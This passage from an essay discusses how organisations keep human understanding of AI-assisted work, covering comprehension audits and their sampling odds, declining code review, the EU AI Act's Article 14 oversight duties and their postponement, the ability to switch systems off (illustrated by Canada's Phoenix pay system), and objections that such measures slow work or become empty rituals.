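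The auditors study the work before they tell the team about the audit. Then they call the people responsible to a meeting of about ninety minutes, with too little notice for cramming. The team may use AI to find and display its work but not to answer questions. The auditors ask what the contribution does, why the team designed it that way and how it fails, and at least one person in the room must have a good answer to each important question. They give the team a pass, a conditional pass or a fail. If the team fails, the company must hold back anything that depends on the work until the team can show that it understands the work. The team can appeal, and the company may not punish individuals.

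Under one clause, if the person who understood an important system leaves, those who continue to build on it get about two months to learn it themselves.

Auditing everything would take too long, but a sample can reveal a widespread problem. If a fraction *f* of contributions is not understood, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

If a tenth of the work isn't understood, 20 audits have an 88 per cent chance (1 − 0.9^20) of finding at least one case, and 44 audits have a 99 per cent chance. If only a twentieth isn't understood, 20 audits have a 64 per cent chance. If a tenth isn't understood but the auditors recognise only seven in ten of the gaps they meet, 20 audits have a 77 per cent chance.

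By the same reasoning as the rule of three, a company that passes 20 checks in a row could still plausibly not understand as much as 14 per cent of its work. The method is good at finding a company that has stopped reading, but it can easily miss a single important piece of code that the company doesn't understand.

Bodkin and colleagues' evidence that reading has declined comes from 224 organisations that publish AI software. They compared early 2024, before AI agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026. By the end, regular contributors were submitting a median of 183 per cent more code. Where there was no sign of AI, another person still reviewed about 80 per cent of ordinary changes, but reviewers' comments per line had fallen to 46 per cent of the old rate. On changes with signs of AI use, comments per line had fallen to 36 per cent of the old rate. For 42 accounts that submitted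 changes in bulk, the share of changes that anyone reviewed had dropped from about half to between 30 and 40 per cent or lower.

If reviewers write the same number of comments on nearly three times as much code, the rate per line falls to about 35 per cent of its earlier level. They may therefore be working as hard as ever but have more code to cover. That would reflect less badly on them than laziness, but urging them to work harder would also be less likely to fix it.

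No company has tried the audits. A trial with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the staff's. The auditors deliberately don't ask why a large AI model behaves as it does, because nobody can explain that yet. A team could therefore pass by explaining exactly how it trained a model, even if nobody understands the model.

The questions also mainly test whether people can explain their work. In the Gothenburg wheel experiment, people got better at explaining their wheels but not much better at predicting how other wheels would behave. Auditors could test prediction too, by asking the team what will happen under some new condition and then trying it.

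### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes understanding a legal requirement for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or judge creditworthiness. One reason the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives for the act is that people often can't find out why an AI system made a decision, such as one on an application for a public benefit.

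According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the supplier must design such a system so that the people who oversee it can:

- properly understand its capacities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware that people tend to trust a machine's output too readily;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or overrule it;
- stop it safely, with a stop button or something similar.

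These duties mostly concern what the overseer is able to do. A supplier can provide everything the article requires, and the official can still approve each recommendation without reading it. Bodkin and colleagues note that the law is unclear about how much the overseer must understand. The article's strictest requirement covers certain systems that identify people by their faces or other features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though there are exceptions for police and border control.

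Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a new law postponed it a week before that date. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. The same law also relaxed organisations' duty to ensure that their staff know enough about AI. They now only have to take measures that support their staff's learning.

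Legal 500 explains that systems already in use before those dates fall under the act only if someone significantly changes their design. Systems meant for public authorities must eventually comply either way, and the original act gave them until August 2030. Owners of other inherited systems therefore have a reason not to change them. The housing program is probably exempt because the act's definition of AI excludes software that only applies rules written by people, though a claimant has just as much trouble finding out why it delayed her money.

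Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and says the delay only postpones the problem. An expert quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complains that too many people see a human overseer as "a panacea" and stop worrying about the AI. Both criticisms of the act could be right, since a rule can demand too much and still achieve little.

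### Being able to switch it off

Being able to switch off a system is useful only if people can manage without it. Suppose a benefits office pays 20,000 households a month, and a clerk working by hand can calculate and pay 100 a day. When the office had a hundred clerks, it could have switched off its program and paid everyone in two days. With ten clerks it would need twenty working days, and by then the next month's payments would be due. With fewer than ten it couldn't keep up, so it couldn't switch the program off even if the manager thought it should. The office could get into this position without anyone choosing it, just by not replacing clerks who retire.

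Losing the people who understand a system can be expensive, as Canada's government found. In 2016 it replaced a pay system about forty years old with one called Phoenix, which was supposed to save C$70 million a year. It had already cut 1,200 pay advisers, many of whom knew the unusual cases in its tens of thousands of pay rules, and replaced them with about 550 people at a new centre. It had no contingency plan for a system-wide failure. By mid-2017 about 150,000 public servants were waiting for someone to deal with a pay problem, and the errors came to more than C$500 million. The repairs have since cost billions.

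Canada's old pay system was hard to maintain, so keeping it forever wasn't a good choice. But the government gave up the system and the people who ran it at almost the same time. If it had run the old and new systems side by side for a year and compared every payslip, it would have paid for both, but the differences would have shown which rules the new one had missed. Running both also teaches staff what the old system did, which nobody may have known in full.

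Other ways to keep the choice open are cheaper. An organisation can insist on holding its data in a form that another supplier's program can read. It can keep a few people who know the manual method, as the Navy does, and have them use it for real work now and then. The benefits office might pay one district by hand for one month a year. Each of these costs money every year and looks like waste until it is needed, so a new manager looking for savings will probably cut it.

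Understanding a system is also less urgent when it can be replaced. If the office can go back to clerks within days, it can risk running a program it only half understands, because a mistake will last only a week. Expensive audits and safety cases are most justified where nobody can go back to the old way.

### Slower work and empty rituals

The main objection to all these measures is that they slow useful work, and the published figures understate the delay. The 150 staff hours for a trial of comprehension audits cover only the meetings. But auditors may pick any piece of work, so people have to understand everything they approve, and they can't approve work faster than they can read it. A team that lets AI write three times as much code will lose much of the gain. If the code runs a cancer trial, patients will wait longer for the result.

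Some of the delay is intentional, since the worry is that people approve what they haven't read. Still, nobody needs to understand every script that draws a chart. It seems sensible to demand the most understanding where a mistake would be hard to reverse or notice, and to let people use the rest on trust. Companies in a race will be tempted to put very little of their work in the first group, so someone outside the company should have a say in what belongs there.

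The other complaint is harder to answer. It holds that these measures preserve only the appearance of understanding. The Nimrod had a safety case and Casner's pilots had been trained, but neither measure ensured understanding. Bodkin and colleagues admit that a trial in which every team passed could mean either that the staff understood their work or that the audits weren't sensitive enough to detect that they didn't.

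Planting a fault is one way to test whether people can still judge what a system is doing. Casner and colleagues secretly disabled the warning system, and Bloomfield proposes using a flawed analysis. The benefits office could add an absurd rule to a test copy of its program, perhaps one that holds payments to anyone whose surname begins with M, and give the clerks its output at their yearly exercise. If they catch it, the exercise is probably worth the day it takes. If they tell the trainer it must be a verification step, the office should change the exercise before running it again.
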